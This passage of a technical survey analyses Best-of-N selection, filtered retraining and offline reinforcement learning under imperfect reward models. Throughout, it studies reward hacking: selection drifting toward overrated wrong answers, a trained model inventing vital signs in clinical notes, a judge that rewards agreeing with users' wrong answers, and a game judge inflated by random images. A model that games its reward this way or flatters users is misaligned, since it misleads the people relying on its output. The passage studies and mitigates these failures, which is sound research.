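Real errors are rarely independent of quality, since a reward model may overrate one particular kind of bad solution. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, make no assumption about the shape of the errors. They measure the reward model on each prompt by its mean squared error on the base policy's own responses,

$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[(\hat r(y)-r(y))^2\big]$$

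where $\hat r$ is the score and $r$ the true reward, both between 0 and 1 here. They compare the selected response with those of some better policy $\pi^*$, and measure how well the base policy covers that policy by the *coverage coefficient*

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

A low $C$ means good coverage. If the base policy solves a problem 20% of the time and $\pi^*$ is the same policy restricted to correct solutions, each correct solution is five times as likely under $\pi^*$, so $C=5$. For a problem that the base policy solves 1% of the time, $C=100$.

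By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a reward model with error $\varepsilon$ on the base policy's responses can misjudge those of $\pi^*$ by $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ on average. For $\varepsilon=0.05$, this is 0.11 when $C=5$ and 0.5 when $C=100$. Huang and colleagues prove that, when $C$ is at least 16, any selection rule that sees only samples, their probabilities and their scores has a case in which it falls short of $\pi^*$ by at least $\frac14\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. More computation cannot remove this shortfall.

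### How many candidates to draw

For Best-of-N, Huang and colleagues bound the shortfall, up to constants and logarithms, by

$$\frac{C}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

The $C/N$ term reflects the risk that none of the candidates is good, which falls as the developer draws more of them. The $\varepsilon\sqrt N$ term comes from the reward model's errors. Best-of-N gives each response $N$ chances to appear, so it can make a response at most $N$ times as likely as under the base policy. The mean squared error among the selected responses can therefore be up to $N\varepsilon^2$.

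With $C=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the bound falls and then rises:

| $N$ | General bound, $C/N+\varepsilon\sqrt N$ | Right-or-wrong tasks, $e^{-N/C}+\varepsilon\sqrt N$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| 18 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 34 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

These figures show how the two effects trade off and do not predict accuracy. The general theorem also requires $N$ to be at least about 15 here, so its first entry is only illustrative. The last column uses a stronger result that holds when no response is more than $C$ times as likely under $\pi^*$ as under the base policy. The 20% example above meets this condition, as do right-or-wrong tasks generally if $\pi^*$ is the base policy restricted to correct solutions. The best $N$ is smaller under this result, but drawing too many candidates does as much harm.

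Suppose a reward model scores 99% of responses exactly. The other 1% have a true reward of 0.5, but the model gives them a score of 1, higher than any other response's score. Its error is $\varepsilon=\sqrt{0.01\times0.5^2}=0.05$. The chance of picking an overrated response is 10% when we take the highest-scoring of 10 candidates, 63% with 100 candidates, and nearly 100% with 1,000.

Huang and colleagues use such rare, overrated responses to prove that Best-of-N can fall short by about $\varepsilon\sqrt N$. They also prove that for every $N$ there is a case with good coverage in which it falls short by about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. In this example that is 0.14, compared with a limit of about 0.05 when $C$ is close to 1, so tuning $N$ does not always make Best-of-N optimal.

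Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable conclusion by measuring performance differently. They use win rate, which is how often the selected response beats a fresh one from the base policy, and measure the reward model's error by how often it misorders two of the base policy's responses. Under these measures, Best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The result also applies to average reward on right-or-wrong tasks, where win rate and average reward are equivalent. But drawing too many candidates still leads to reward hacking.

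Their remedy is to pick at random from the top $1/M$ of the scores, with $M$ fixed. Drawing more samples then does no harm, because the rule never makes a response more than about $M$ times as likely as before. In retraining, this means keeping the trajectories that score above a fixed percentile. More generally, a filter with acceptance rate $Z$ makes no trajectory more than $1/Z$ times as likely, so the average error in the kept data is at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt Z$. If a developer samples 1,000 trajectories for a prompt and keeps the top 10%, this limit is 0.16 in the running example. Keeping only the highest-scoring one raises the limit to 1.6, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

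### Whether the decline is inevitable

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton documented how true reward rises and then falls as a model is optimised against a learned reward model. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and measured how the gold score changed as they optimised against the smaller ones. The models are long out of date, but researchers still use the set-up.

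Khalaf and colleagues call their main theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows four outcomes as $N$ grows. The true reward may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Because the true reward changes direction at most once, a developer with some true labels can search for the best $N$ without worrying about a second peak at a larger $N$.

They state this for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the good solutions are those scoring between the 50th and 90th percentiles, plus those in the top 0.1%. Best-of-N then picks a good solution 40% of the time with one candidate, 60% with four, 5% with 50 and 63% with 1,000, so its success rate rises, falls and rises again. The conclusion holds if the true reward itself changes direction at most once as the score increases.

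Khalaf and colleagues trained reward models with 44 million parameters on labels from a larger reward model, then used them to select among 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. With some of the small models, the larger model's score for the selected responses rose and then fell as selection became stronger. The scores from other small models conflicted with the larger model's so consistently that not selecting at all worked best.

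### A pessimistic selection rule

Best-of-N has a single setting, $N$, that controls both how widely it searches and how far it trusts the scores. Huang and colleagues separate the two by adding a caution parameter $\beta$. Their rule works as follows:

1. Draw $N$ responses from the base policy and score them.
2. Find the cut-off $\lambda$ at which the weights $w(y)=\max\{0,(\hat r(y)-\lambda)/\beta\}$ average 1 over these responses.
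3. Draw $N$ more responses and go through them in order, accepting each with probability $w(y)/w_{\max}$, where $w_{\max}=(1-\lambda)/\beta$ is the weight of a response with a perfect score.
4. Return the first accepted response or, if there is none, one further draw.

For the eight pencil solutions and $\beta=0.1$, the cut-off is 0.63. Solutions 1, 2 and 3 get weights of 3.2, 2.8 and 2.1, and the others get zero. If the policy produces all eight equally often, the pessimistic rule returns these three about 40%, 35% and 26% of the time. Best-of-N would pick solution 1, which is correct, while the pessimistic rule sometimes returns solution 3, the polished wrong answer. The pessimistic rule is therefore less accurate than best-of-N when the top-scoring solution is correct, but it offers protection when that solution is wrong.

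The rule approximates the policy that maximises the average score minus $\beta$ times the $\chi^2$ divergence from the base policy. This divergence is half the amount by which the new policy's coverage coefficient exceeds one, so the objective penalises the quantity that determines how much the reward model's errors can grow. No response becomes more than $w_{\max}$ times as likely as under the base policy, however large $N$ is. Extra samples only bring the output closer to a fixed target distribution, so the guarantee does not weaken as $N$ grows. With $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt C$, the shortfall is of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which matches the lower bound for any rule. In practice, the developer knows neither $\varepsilon$ nor $C$, and so has to tune $\beta$.

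Step 3 is an accept-or-reject filter, so a developer could also build a training set by keeping every response it accepts.

Huang and colleagues tested both rules on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math word problems. They sampled 20,000 responses per problem and drew candidates from that pool. With OASST, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, Best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as $N$ grew, while the pessimistic rule's accuracy kept rising. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the base policy, Phi-3-Mini, with up to 8,192 candidates and the best $\beta$ for each reward model.

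| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | Pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, choosing the best of 8,192 solutions was worse than taking one at random. The pessimistic rule prevented that loss but gained almost nothing, and with the two strongest reward models the rule made no clear difference. Improving the reward model helped far more than improving the rule. Huang and colleagues suspect that the rules perform so similarly because answers are graded only as right or wrong, a setting where theory predicts that Best-of-N does well. They expect a larger gap in tasks where the reasoning is also graded.

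A simpler hedge is soft Best-of-N, which picks a candidate at random but favours those with higher scores. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found that it reduces over-optimisation, especially when the reward model is poor.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

The pessimistic rule limits how far the whole distribution can move, regardless of which scores are doubtful. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead estimate the uncertainty of each score. They train a small network on typical responses from the base policy to predict the reward model's internal activations. The network predicts poorly on unfamiliar responses, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the score and pick the response with the highest adjusted score.

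They trained the network on GSM8K responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and tested it there, on MATH-500 and on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks. OASST supplied the scores. These are the accuracies with 512 candidates:

| Test | Score only | Score minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

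On GSM8K, accuracy with score-only selection peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% as the number of candidates grew. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and fell 1.5 points by 512 candidates, so the penalty reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

The last column shows that ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the most typical response worked best on the two harder tests. Typical responses also tend to use the required answer format, and in an example that Yu and colleagues analyse, the overrated response was wrong and incorrectly formatted. Some of the gain may therefore come from formatting rather than better judgements of reasoning. A filter with this penalty would probably also reject unusual but correct solutions, such as the one that counts in boxes.

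### From selecting responses to retraining on them

Most of these results concern choosing one response to show a user. If a developer trains on the selected responses, the same bounds apply on the training prompts, provided the retrained model reproduces the selected distribution exactly. In practice, retraining adds its own error. If the retrained policy's probability for every set of responses is within $\delta$ of the selected distribution's, its average true reward can be up to $\delta$ lower. The model might generalise away from the overrated trajectories, but nothing in the loss encourages this.

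A larger $N$ also makes the refit harder, because the Best-of-N distribution can be further from the base policy. Aminian and colleagues cite an upper bound of $\log N-1+1/N$ on the KL divergence between the two, so the divergence is at most about 1.8 for 16 candidates and 3.6 for 100.

Repeating the selection makes it much more extreme. Suppose a developer retrains on the best of 10 trajectories, then samples from the new policy and takes the best of 10 again. If the new policy exactly reproduces the distribution of the selected trajectories and the reward model stays the same, each final choice is the best of 10 winners from groups of 10. Two rounds are then equivalent to taking the best of 100, and three rounds to taking the best of 1,000. In the running example, the $\varepsilon\sqrt N$ term grows from 0.16 after one round to 0.5 after two and 1.6 after three. Keeping the top 10% in each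 round compounds in the same way, but keeping everything above a fixed score threshold does not.

### Measuring the reward model again

Like a false positive rate, the error $\varepsilon$ can change when the policy changes, so the developer has to measure it again after each round. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that more labels on the original policy's responses may not solve this. A reward model that cannot match human preferences everywhere learns the best approximation for the responses in its training data. Even with unlimited data from the original policy, that approximation is generally not the best one for a later policy. In a toy task with two-dimensional actions, the reward model's accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward rose and then declined.

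They propose retraining the reward model on its existing labels, giving more weight to pairs of responses that the current policy is more likely to produce. The weight of a pair is

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)\,\pi(y_2)}{\pi_0(y_1)\,\pi_0(y_2)}$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses. They then continue training the policy against the corrected reward model, using online reinforcement learning. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, the share of summaries that a gold reward model preferred to the reference rose from 62.9% with standard training to 73.6% with the correction.

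Much of this gain came from another change, which was to move the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Ackermann and colleagues also raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep them from varying too much, which made them nearly equal. The experiment is stronger evidence that the problem exists than that this remedy works.

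For filtered retraining with a pass-or-fail filter and an ideal refit, the correction gives equal weight to all pairs on a given prompt in which the filter accepts both responses, and zero weight to the rest. The developer would therefore retrain the reward model only on labelled pairs in which both responses pass. At the pencil problem's acceptance rate of 3/8, that leaves 14% of the labels. If the filter is strict, the developer may need new labels.

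A reward model does not always become less accurate as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports online training runs in which a judge supplied the reward and an answer key showed whether each of the 25,600 samples was correct. The gap between reward and true correctness, which could be measured only with the answer key, stayed flat throughout, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's actual accuracy.

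When labels are scarce, developers can detect the reward model's errors with fewer labels by having people check the selected trajectories instead of random ones. If the reward model overrates one response in 100, a random sample of 50 base-policy responses has a 61% chance of containing no overrated ones. Among the responses selected by Best-of-100, 63% are overrated, so a random sample of five has less than a 1% chance of containing none.

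Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a method in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. They start from the policy produced by optimising against the uncorrected judge, shift the sampling towards its less likely outputs, and label the outputs they sample. In one experiment, they revised a judge of clinical notes using eight labelled notes and trained a model against it with DPO. The original model invented three or more vital signs in 1.6% of its notes. After training, this rate rose to 19.8% if the eight notes came from the original model, and fell to 1.0% if they came from the new sampling method. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, provided the labels in place of physicians.

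A more controlled test used a judge that rewarded agreement with the user's wrong answers to trivia questions. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time at first, and optimising against the judge would have raised this to 37.7%. With 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers, the error rate was still above 33%, because almost all of those answers were correct. With 256 labels from the new method, it was 2.1%.

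## Theory: what can be learned from a fixed dataset with one score per trajectory

Guarantees for Best-of-N treat a whole solution as a single choice. But a language model makes hundreds or thousands of choices in a row, and a score for the complete trajectory does not show which of them mattered. This limits what retraining can achieve even when every score is correct.

### Small errors over many steps

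Retraining teaches the policy how to continue the partial solutions in the kept data. If the retrained policy has a 1% chance at each step of writing something that no kept trajectory contains, it has a 39% chance of doing so at least once in 50 steps. In the pencil problem, it might write "5 × 12 = 50". No kept solution contains that line, so the loss does not constrain what the policy writes next. Solution 2 checks its answer, but the check succeeds, so the data contain no example of what to do when a check fails.

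Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, bound the damage for a method very close to RFT, which imitates the trajectories with the highest true reward. Each of $H$ steps earns a reward between 0 and 1. Let $L$ be the average KL divergence per step between an ideal refit and the trained policy, measured on the kept data. The trained policy then falls short of the ideal refit by at most

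$$C_\rho\,H^2\sqrt{2L}$$

where $C_\rho$ is the largest factor by which the ideal refit visits any situation more often than the kept data do. One factor of $H$ reflects the number of chances to go wrong, and the other the reward that a mistake can cost.

A tighter bound holds for text written in one turn on a single training problem. The divergence over a whole solution is the sum of the divergences at each token, so by Pinsker's inequality the success rate falls by at most $\sqrt{HL/2}$. With a divergence of 0.0001 per token, the bound is 16 percentage points for a 500-token solution and 50 for a 5,000-token one. On new problems $L$ may be much larger, and neither bound limits it there.

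Errors also accumulate when a process reward model guides generation step by step, as in a search for reasoning traces to train on. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the task is to generate random strings of the letters a, b and c that contain no c. The process reward model is exact, except that it overrates every partial string ending in a. If it overrates them by 10%, the probability of some sets of strings is off by about 6 percentage points for strings of 10 letters, 19 points for 100 letters and 55 points for 1,000. Every string is still correct, because none contains c, but the strings no longer follow the intended distribution.

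### Measuring coverage step by step

A dataset is most informative about decisions that it contains often. Theorists measure this with *state-action concentrability*. Let $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches situation $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$ there. Then

$$C_{sa}(\pi)=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\pi_0}(s,a)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base policy. A low value means that the dataset contains each of $\pi$'s decisions reasonably often.

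Suppose an agent first picks a data source and then writes a query. The base policy picks the right source 20% of the time and writes a good query 50% of the time, whichever source it picked. A better policy always does both. At the first step, the ratio of the better policy's probability to the base policy's is 1/0.2 = 5. If the situation at the second step does not include the choice of source, the ratio there is 1/0.5 = 2, and $C_{sa}$ is the larger of the two, 5. If it does include the choice of source, the base policy reaches the right source and writes a good query only 10% of the time, so the ratio is 1/0.1 = 10 and $C_{sa}=10$.

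The ratio for whole trajectories is 10 in both cases. This ratio, called *trajectory concentrability*, is never smaller than $C_{sa}$ and can be far larger. If the base policy makes each of 20 independent decisions correctly half the time, and each situation consists only of the step number, $C_{sa}$ is 2 but trajectory concentrability is $2^{20}$, about a million.

### The cost of having one label per trajectory

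A learner with one label per trajectory has to infer how much each step contributed to it. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) shows that this takes less extra data than one might expect, provided the label is a sum of rewards for individual steps. The paper's method finds the step rewards whose sums best fit the labels, adds them to the dataset, then runs any ordinary offline reinforcement learning algorithm.

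Errors in the fitted rewards can cancel out on the base policy's trajectories but add up on the new policy's. In a 20-step trajectory, for example, the fitted rewards might be 0.01 too high for each good action and 0.01 too low for each bad one. If the base policy takes good and bad actions equally often, its total fitted reward is typically off by 0.045. For a policy that always takes the good action, the total is off by 0.2, or 4.5 times as much. Jia and colleagues prove a bound on this growth that depends on the state-action concentrability $C_{sa}$ and the number of steps $H$. A later version of their result limits the factor to $\sqrt{H\,C_{sa}}$, which is 6.3 here.

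*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) works out how much data this setting requires. The dataset contains $n$ trajectories from the base policy, each with $H$ steps. Every step earns a reward between 0 and 1, but the learner doesn't get these rewards. Instead, it gets one label $Y$ per trajectory, between 0 and $H$, which may be noisy but equals the trajectory's total reward on average. The aim is to find a policy with a high expected total reward.

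Their algorithm, OPAC (Outcome-based Pessimistic Actor-Critic), estimates both a reward $r(s,a)$ for each step and a value $f(s,a)$, the total reward still to come after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. It works as follows:

1. Start with a policy that chooses among all actions with equal probability.
2. Choose $f$ and $r$ to minimise the sum of three terms, with a weight $c$ on the last two:

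$$\underbrace{\sum_h \hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[f(s_h,\pi)-f(s_h,a_h)\big]}_{\text{advantage over recorded actions}}+\;c\cdot\text{Bellman error}\;+\;c\cdot\underbrace{\hat{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\big(Y-\textstyle\sum_h r(s_h,a_h)\big)^2\Big]}_{\text{fit to the labels}}$$

3. Multiply the probability of each action by $\exp(f(s,a)/\eta)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the update, and rescale.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then return one of the resulting policies at random.

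Here $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ is an average over the dataset, and $f(s,\pi)$ is the average value that $f$ assigns to the current policy's actions in state $s$. The Bellman error measures how far $f(s_h,a_h)$ is from the reward for that step plus the value of the next state. The first term makes the algorithm pessimistic because, among the functions $f$ that fit the data, it favours those that rate the current policy's actions lowest relative to the recorded ones.

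With enough repetitions and suitable function classes, the policy $\hat\pi$ that OPAC returns satisfies

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\tilde O\!\left(H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}(\pi^*)}{n}}\right)$$

with high probability, where $J$ is the expected total reward, $\pi^*$ is the best policy in the class, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The data need to cover only the best policy. Coming within $\Delta$ of it takes about $H^4C_{sa}/\Delta^2$ trajectories. Doubling the number of steps therefore requires 16 times as many trajectories for the same shortfall, or four times as many for the same shortfall as a share of the maximum reward.

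Ren and Xie also prove that no algorithm can improve on the dependence on $H$ and $n$. In their hard case, each step offers two actions, one slightly better than the other, and the situation consists only of the step number. The label is either 0 or $H$, like a pass-or-fail verdict, and the chance of getting $H$ is proportional to the total reward. Choosing the better action at one step raises that chance by only $1/H$ of the difference between the two actions' rewards. The learner has to detect this small effect amid the variation from all the other steps.

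If the learner saw a reward for every step, the known lower limit would be of order $H^3/\Delta^2$ trajectories. Having only one label per trajectory therefore increases the number needed by a factor of $H$. The lower bound has a constant of about a thousandth and covers only cases where $C_{sa}$ is at most 2, so these results describe how data requirements grow, but not how many trajectories a developer needs.

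Ren and Xie extend the guarantee to labels that only record which of two trajectories a person preferred, the usual training data for reward models. The rate is the same, but the constants can be very large. If each extra point of total reward multiplies the odds of winning a comparison by $e$ (about 2.7) and trajectories have 20 steps, the constant in their bound exceeds 30,000. This is because comparisons between very unequal trajectories give little information about how much their rewards differ.

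### When every step has to succeed

These results change completely if a trajectory succeeds only when all of its steps do. The label is then the product of the step rewards, not the sum. In Ren and Xie's example, each of $H$ steps again has two actions, but exactly one is right, and the base policy chooses between them at random. They prove that, for any offline learner, there is a case where the expected shortfall is at least

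$$\tfrac14\left(1-n\,2^{1-H}\right)$$

The best possible success rate is 1, but with 20 steps, no learner can guarantee getting within 1/8 of it with fewer than about 262,000 trajectories, even though $C_{sa}$ is only 2.

If the developer samples 10,000 trajectories, there is a 99% chance that all of them fail, so RFT has no successes to train on. Training on the failures would hardly help, because each one rules out only one of about a million possible sequences. By contrast, a correct verdict on each step of a single trajectory would reveal the whole solution, because wherever the recorded action is wrong, the other one must be right. This is a strong argument for process reward models when success is rare, if the models are accurate enough.

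Ren and Xie relate their example to mathematical reasoning, where one wrong step can spoil a solution. The comparison is loose because most problems have many correct solutions, and a wrong step sometimes leads to the right answer. A language model also brings knowledge from other problems, whereas the learner in the theorem starts with none. The result applies most directly to problems that the base policy almost never solves. When even one attempt in a hundred succeeds, a developer can find successful examples by drawing a few hundred samples.

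### Which assumptions fit language-model reasoning

OPAC's guarantee does not cover plain RFT, which does not estimate step rewards or values and discards the failed trajectories that OPAC learns from. The lower bounds do apply to RFT, because they hold for any method that learns only from the labelled dataset.

Even for a developer willing to implement OPAC, several assumptions are a poor fit:

- *Labels that are right on average.* An exact answer check meets this condition if only the final answer matters. A reward model that consistently overrates polished but wrong solutions does not, and more data would not correct it.
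- *Rewards that add up.* A correct final answer is not a sum of credits for separate steps. A developer can force it into this form by giving all the reward to the last step, but that reward then has to depend on the whole solution.
- *Situations that recur.* For a language model, the situation is the whole text so far. The last step therefore identifies the entire trajectory, and $C_{sa}$ is as large as trajectory concentrability. In the 20-step example it rises from 2 to about a million.
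- *Suitable function classes.* The candidate step rewards must include the true ones, and the candidate values must be able to represent one-step predictions under every candidate reward. Developers have no practical way to check this for a large neural network.

Coverage looks better when measured by the ratio of next-token probabilities given the same preceding text. Rohatgi and colleagues note that this ratio can be at most 2 at every step while the ratio for the whole sequence reaches $2^H$. An algorithm can take advantage of the smaller per-token ratio if it has an accurate estimate of the value of every partial solution, but a filter that scores only complete trajectories does not provide these estimates.

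### What the filter loses by discarding failures

Suppose one trajectory is good only in its first half and another only in its second half. Both fail, so the filter discards both, and RFT cannot combine the good halves. If the base policy gets each half right 10% of the time, independently, only 1% of trajectories succeed. A batch of 100 samples may contain no successes, even though about ten will have a good first half and about ten a good second half.

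When two failed trajectories each contain a good half, their failure labels do not show which halves were good. To combine the good halves, a learner needs scores for individual steps, or successful trajectories that pass through the same intermediate situation. For example, a coding agent's dataset might contain two kinds of task. In the first, the agent has to find the faulty file, and it sometimes does but always writes a bad fix. In the second, it starts with the right file open and writes a good fix. RFT keeps only trajectories from the second kind, so it never trains the agent to find the file. Dynamic programming would learn that opening the right file is valuable, because it estimates the value of a situation from the best continuation available there.

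Brandfonbrener and colleagues use an equivalent example, with three situations and two steps, to prove that imitation has this weakness. They study return-conditioned learning, which trains a policy on every trajectory, labeled with its total reward, and conditions the policy on a high reward at test time. Dynamic programming easily finds the successful route in this example. Even with unlimited data, the return-conditioned policy takes that route at most half the time, and it never does when the high reward is specified in the usual way.

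They also tested this by training small neural networks to steer a point around a wall. In an easy version, a return-conditioned policy given only its current position did almost as well as dynamic programming. A policy given its whole history failed, because every recorded trajectory from its starting position continued to the wrong place. A language model also conditions on its whole history, so it can combine parts of different trajectories only if it generalises across texts that describe the same situation in different words.

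Return-conditioned learning can learn from low-reward trajectories, while filtering discards them. Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that matching the best policy may require keeping a share of the data that shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Their guarantees for dynamic programming avoid this exponential dependence, but its practical advantage is less clear. It did better on most of the simulated control tasks they tried, but not on a small set of human demonstrations. For language tasks, *Q-SFT* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2024) cites evaluations in which supervised training often beat methods that learn values. It attributes this to a mismatch between learning values and the next-token prediction that language models start from.

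### Lucky successes

A filter on results can also reward bad decisions that happened to turn out well. Suppose an agent has to report a figure before a deadline. It can read a slightly outdated table, which always scores 0.8, or call a live service, which scores 0.95 if it responds in time and 0 otherwise. The service responds in time on only 20% of calls, so calling it scores 0.19 on average. The base policy chooses each option half the time, so its average score is 0.495.

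A threshold of 0.9 keeps only trajectories in which the policy called the live service and the service happened to respond. The retrained policy always calls the service, and its average reward falls to 0.19. The reward model scored the kept trajectories correctly, since each earned 0.95, but the retrained policy cannot reproduce them because it doesn't control whether the service responds. With Best-of-N, retraining on the selected decisions gives an average reward of 0.59 for two candidates, 0.45 for eight and 0.21 for 32. Drawing more candidates eventually makes the retrained policy worse, even though every score is exact.

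Pass-or-fail scores are less dangerous. Suppose a careful method succeeds 90% of the time and a shortcut 30%, and the base policy takes the shortcut 80% of the time. The shortcut still accounts for 57% of the successful trajectories. Retraining on them raises the success rate from 42% to 56%, still well below the careful method's 90%.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe a gambling task where one action always earns 1 and another sometimes earns 1 but averages −2.5. A third of the trajectories that earned exactly 1 came from gambling. A policy that imitates those trajectories gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it has. They prove that imitation can reliably reproduce a result only if knowing the result would not change the odds of the environment's responses. The gambling task does not meet this condition because the gamble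 always pays off in the selected trajectories but only sometimes in the environment.

Their remedy is to group trajectories by the agent's behaviour and replace each trajectory's reward with its group's average. On the puzzle game 2048, this raised performance from 0.57 to 0.81 of the maximum. The experiments used games and return-conditioned policies, but the same problem arises for a language model that imitates successful tool use.

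Single-turn reasoning avoids randomness from the environment. As Hong and colleagues point out, adding a token to a text has a fully predictable result, while a reply from a user or an outside system may be unpredictable. If a written solution passes an exact check once, the same text will pass every time. For environments without randomness, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that an ideal refit to the trajectories above a threshold always reaches that threshold, provided there are such trajectories from every starting point. If each response from the environment can differ from its usual value with probability $p$, the guarantee weakens by up to $p\,(1/\alpha+2)\,H^2$, where $\alpha$ is the smallest chance, from any starting point, that a base-policy trajectory clears the threshold.

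Some tools, such as a calculator, always return the same result, but a web search or an unreliable software test may not. Single-turn solutions can still be lucky in another sense, as when "12 − 5 = 7" happens to give the right answer to the pencil problem.

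## Experiments that vary the filter's errors and hold the rest fixed

A filter's error rates let us calculate how many wrong trajectories pass it, but not what a language model learns from them. Measuring that requires varying the filter's errors while keeping the base policy, the number of kept trajectories and the training recipe the same. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough experiments of this kind. Its filters are program checks, and in the central experiments the researchers inserted the wrong trajectories themselves, so applying the results to a learned reward model requires further argument.

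### A launch check for generated games

Their first task is to turn a one-paragraph brief into a complete project for Godot, a game engine. One malformed file can stop the whole project from running. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 111 reference projects and then ran three rounds of the following procedure:

1. Sample eight projects for each of the 111 training briefs.
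2. Start each project in the engine and keep those that launch without a parse, loading or resource error, up to two per brief.
3. Add the kept projects to the training set and retrain from the original model.

They tested each model on 25 briefs from four families of games that were absent from training. The share of attempts that launched cleanly rose from 8.8% to 13.6% after the first round, 30.9% after the second and 42.2% after the third. Across three random seeds for the training, the final figure averaged 43.7%. The kept projects covered 48 of the training briefs in the first round, 77 in the second and 101 in the third, so later rounds added problems that the model had not solved before. Projects by a later model were also better training data. With the number of projects and the coverage held at first-round levels, training on them gave a launch rate of 22.4% instead of 13.6%.

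The gains came mostly from making rare successes common. On four of the test briefs, the starting model had no clean launches in 32 attempts, but it had between 3 and 23 per brief when given another 512 attempts on each.

To test the filter, Zhou and colleagues repeated the first round with a lenient check that only required the engine to open the project and quit. This check accepted 887 of the 888 sampled projects, although only 73 of them launched cleanly. The training set was the same size as before, but 54 of its 67 projects were broken. The retrained model launched cleanly 8.6% of the time, so changing the filter erased the whole first-round gain.

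A game can launch cleanly without following its brief, so a judge that played no part in training compared the code with the brief. Over the three rounds, the number of attempts out of 100 that both launched and implemented the brief rose from 5.0 to 14.4. The launch rate, which the filter measured, rose much more, so the figures imply that the share of launching projects that followed their brief fell from about 57% to 34%.

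A language model, GPT-5.5, gives the benchmark's official score after viewing the running game. When Zhou and colleagues replaced plain coloured rectangles with real images and left the game's code unchanged, the art score rose to 1.8 times its earlier value. Randomly chosen images raised it as much as relevant ones. The judge gave almost the same score each time it saw the same frame, so averaging repeated scores would not have removed the error.

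### How the gain depends on precision

For a finer measurement, Zhou and colleagues used introductory programming problems from the APPS dataset, where a solution counts as correct if it passes every unit test. After light fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B solved 20.4% of 470 held-out problems on the first attempt. They retrained it on sets of 1,300 of its own solutions and varied only the precision, by replacing correct solutions with wrong ones to the same problems. The gains below are averages over 23 training runs.

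| Precision | Gain in percentage points | Gain if proportional to precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 0.875 | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 0.75 | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 0.5 | 3.59 | 3.69 |
| 0.25 | 1.89 | 1.85 |

The gain from training is close to proportional to the filter's precision, and training does not suddenly fail at any level. At least on this task, a developer whose data are three-quarters correct can expect about three-quarters of the gain from clean data.

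Precision alone does not determine the gain, though. A model trained on a different selection of 1,300 solutions that also passed every test gained only 5.15 points. The kind of mistake matters too. When every solution in the set was wrong but passed at least half of its tests, the model still gained 2.11 points. When every solution was wrong and merely had valid syntax, the first-attempt success rate did not change, and the share of problems solved within eight attempts fell by 3.16 points.

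He, Choi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *HARDTESTGEN* that 60% of the programs that pass the APPS tests are wrong. The share is probably lower for introductory problems, but the true precision of even the cleanest set was presumably below 1, because some wrong programs would have passed the tests. Similar tests were also used to grade the retrained models, so some of the measured gain may be in passing weak tests.

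### Accepting wrong solutions and rejecting right ones

The table above concerns false positives. To compare them with false negatives, Zhou and colleagues sampled 48 solutions per problem and built training sets of 944 solutions, with the same number for each problem in every set. These are the effects on the held-out success rate, relative to the clean set:

| Error introduced | Change in points | 95% interval |
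|---|---|---|
| Hide three quarters of each problem's correct solutions | −0.03 | −0.74 to +0.63 |
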